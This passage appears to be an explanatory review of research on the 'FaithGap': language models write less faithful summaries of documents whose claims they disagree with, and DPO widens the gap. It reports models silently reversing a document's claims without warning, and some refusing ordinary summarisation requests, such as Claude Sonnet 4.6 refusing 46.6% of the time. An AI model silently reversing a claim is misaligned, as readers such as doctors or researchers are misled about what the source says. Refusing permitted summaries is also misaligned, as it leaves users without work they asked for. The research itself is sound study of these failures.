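All 22 checkpoints had a positive gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 points. Every checkpoint was faithful at least 94% of the time on claims it agreed with, so the gap doesn't come from general difficulty with summarising. The gap averaged 30.7 points on claims related to safety, which include medical misinformation and stereotypes, and 16.8 on mathematics and neutral facts. It was close to zero on open questions, such as the nature of consciousness, where a model should have no firm belief.

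Larger models in a family usually had larger gaps. The gap was 7.2 points for Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 26.1 for the 70-billion version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, at 32.3 points, compared with 20.5 for GPT-4o and 15.8 for DeepSeek-V3. Asking for step-by-step reasoning first often widened the gap, raising the larger Llama's to 40.7 points.

Two open model families, Tulu-3 and OLMo-3, have checkpoints from each stage of training. Both use SFT first, then DPO, and finally reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, such as mathematics problems.

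| Model | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu-3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

The gap at least doubled during DPO in all four models, and reinforcement learning did little to close it. On safety-related claims that Tulu-3 70B disagreed with, the share of its summaries that were faithful fell from 90.9% after SFT to 36.3% after DPO, while the share that stated the opposite of the document without any warning rose from 6.2% to 46.9%.

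Zahraei and colleagues describe this as a shift from visible hedging to silent reversal. This is slightly misleading for this model, where the main change was in the number of reversals. Reversals already outnumbered hedges after SFT, and hedges also became more common after DPO, rising from 2.3% to 4.9%.

They also tested whether training changed which existing summaries the models preferred. They sampled 128 summaries per document from the final OLMo-3 7B model, then had earlier checkpoints score the same summaries. The score measured how much seeing the document raised a summary's average log-probability per token, similar to the score Jia and colleagues use to check faithfulness. On safety-related claims, the preference for faithful summaries weakened sharply at the DPO stage and only partly recovered. On other claims, the final model preferred faithful summaries more strongly than the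 model did before any fine-tuning. Every checkpoint scored the same summaries, so a change in writing style can't explain the result.

The invented documents are more forceful than much of what people write, so silent reversals may be much rarer in ordinary use than the main test suggests. When seven models summarised 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation, 37% to 46% of the summaries were unfaithful with an ordinary prompt, but there were almost no silent reversals. Most of the errors were hedges, such as changing a firm statement to something the author "claims", which is still unfaithful.

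### What the preference pairs teach

Zahraei and colleagues propose that DPO widens the gap because faithful summaries of false or harmful documents are the rejected responses in its training pairs. Training on such pairs would favor changing a claim over repeating it.

To test the role of safety training, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B themselves with Tulu 3's data and methods. They used a language model to find the conversations in which the assistant refused, warned or was otherwise cautious. They then made a second version of the data without these conversations, repeating some of the remaining examples to keep the amount of training the same.

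| Training data | Gap after SFT | Gap after DPO | Added by DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9.7 | 21.8 | 12.1 |
| Without safety examples | 8.7 | 20.2 | 11.5 |

Removing the safety examples hardly changed the average gap, because two opposite effects nearly cancelled out. After DPO, faithfulness was 7.5 points better on safety-related claims but slightly worse on mathematics and neutral facts. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that safety training is a main cause of unfaithfulness on safety-related claims. Their results show that it contributes, but DPO still added 11.5 points without it, so something else in the pairs must matter more overall. It may be a general preference for true statements. A judge who compares two summaries of a report that the Earth is flat may choose the one that corrects the claim, even though no safety rule applies.

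The improvement came with large losses on other tests. Without the safety examples, the model's average score on safety tests after DPO fell from 80.1 to 48.4, and its score on general ability fell from 64.3 to 59.1.

An experiment with rebuilt preference pairs gives more direct evidence that preferences matter. Zahraei and colleagues took Tulu-3 8B after SFT and reran DPO with faithful summaries of disagreeable documents as the preferred responses. The gap was 10.7 points, compared with 21.6 after ordinary DPO. Some of this improvement may be specific to the task, because the new pairs trained the model on the same kind of document used in the test.

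They also measured Tulu 3's reward model, which scores responses according to human or machine preferences. It scored the faithful response above the unfaithful one in 97.4% of pairs on open questions but only 78.6% on safety-related claims. These responses came from fixed templates. With real model outputs, the reward model showed no significant preference on safety-related claims, possibly because the unfaithful outputs were fluent corrections. DPO trains directly on preference pairs without a reward model, so this is only indirect evidence about what models learn from DPO.

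DPO can also make a model follow documents more closely. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) tested a version called Context-DPO, which trains models to prefer answers based on the supplied text. On questions about passages with altered facts, Llama-3.1-8B gave the passage's exact answer 76.7% of the time, up from 49.0%. On another test, which used conflicting documents, it rose only from 53.1% to 53.7%, and Qwen3-8B didn't improve on either test. Context-DPO's developers also built the test on which it did well. Even so, the Llama result shows that DPO doesn't have to cause the loss of faithfulness seen in Tulu-3.

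These results don't isolate the effect of who wrote the text. Ordinary SFT and DPO both use off-policy text, but the gap was much smaller after SFT than after DPO, so off-policy text alone can't explain the jump after DPO. The two stages also differ in their loss, their examples and possibly their mix of writers, and no run changed who wrote the responses while keeping the preferences the same.

Researchers would need four DPO runs from the same SFT checkpoint to separate the effect of who wrote the summaries from the effect of which summaries are preferred. Two runs would train the model to prefer faithful summaries, and two would train it to prefer corrected ones. In each pair, one run would use summaries in the model's own words and the other would use another model's. If the two preferences produced a gap in faithfulness whichever model wrote the summaries, the content would be responsible.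 If the gap was also larger with the other model's wording, the author would matter as well.

### When a model should override its source

One could object that a model sometimes ought to depart from a document. A parent who reads the false claim that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs could act on it, so a developer might reasonably prefer a model that doesn't repeat it. On this view, a large FaithGap could mean that safety training worked.

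Zahraei and colleagues answer that the fault lies in making the change secretly. They agree that a model should intervene when a user asks for advice, such as whether to drink bleach, but they distinguish this from a request to report what a document claims. They count a summary as faithful if it states the document's claim accurately and adds a separate warning that the claim is false. If the model silently reverses the claim, the reader cannot tell that the original was different, which could mislead a doctor reviewing a patient's notes or a researcher collecting false claims.

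This is a strong argument against silent reversal, but the FaithGap also counts refusals and openly stated corrections as unfaithful. On safety-related claims it disagreed with, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 46.6% of the time and silently reversed only 1.3% of the claims, while Tulu-3 70B after DPO reversed 46.9%. Refusals and silent reversals both widen the gap, but only silent reversals mislead the reader about what the document says. The prompt also asked for a one-sentence summary, which left little room for a separate warning.

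Disclosure can conflict with an instruction to be faithful. The researchers prompted models to report only what the document stated and to add no "knowledge, opinion, or judgment". This raised GPT-4o's faithfulness on disagreeable claims from 78.6% to 96.1%. But Gemma-3-12B, which had often reported stereotypes accurately and then added a warning, stopped adding warnings, and its faithfulness on those documents fell from 86.9% to 60.6%.
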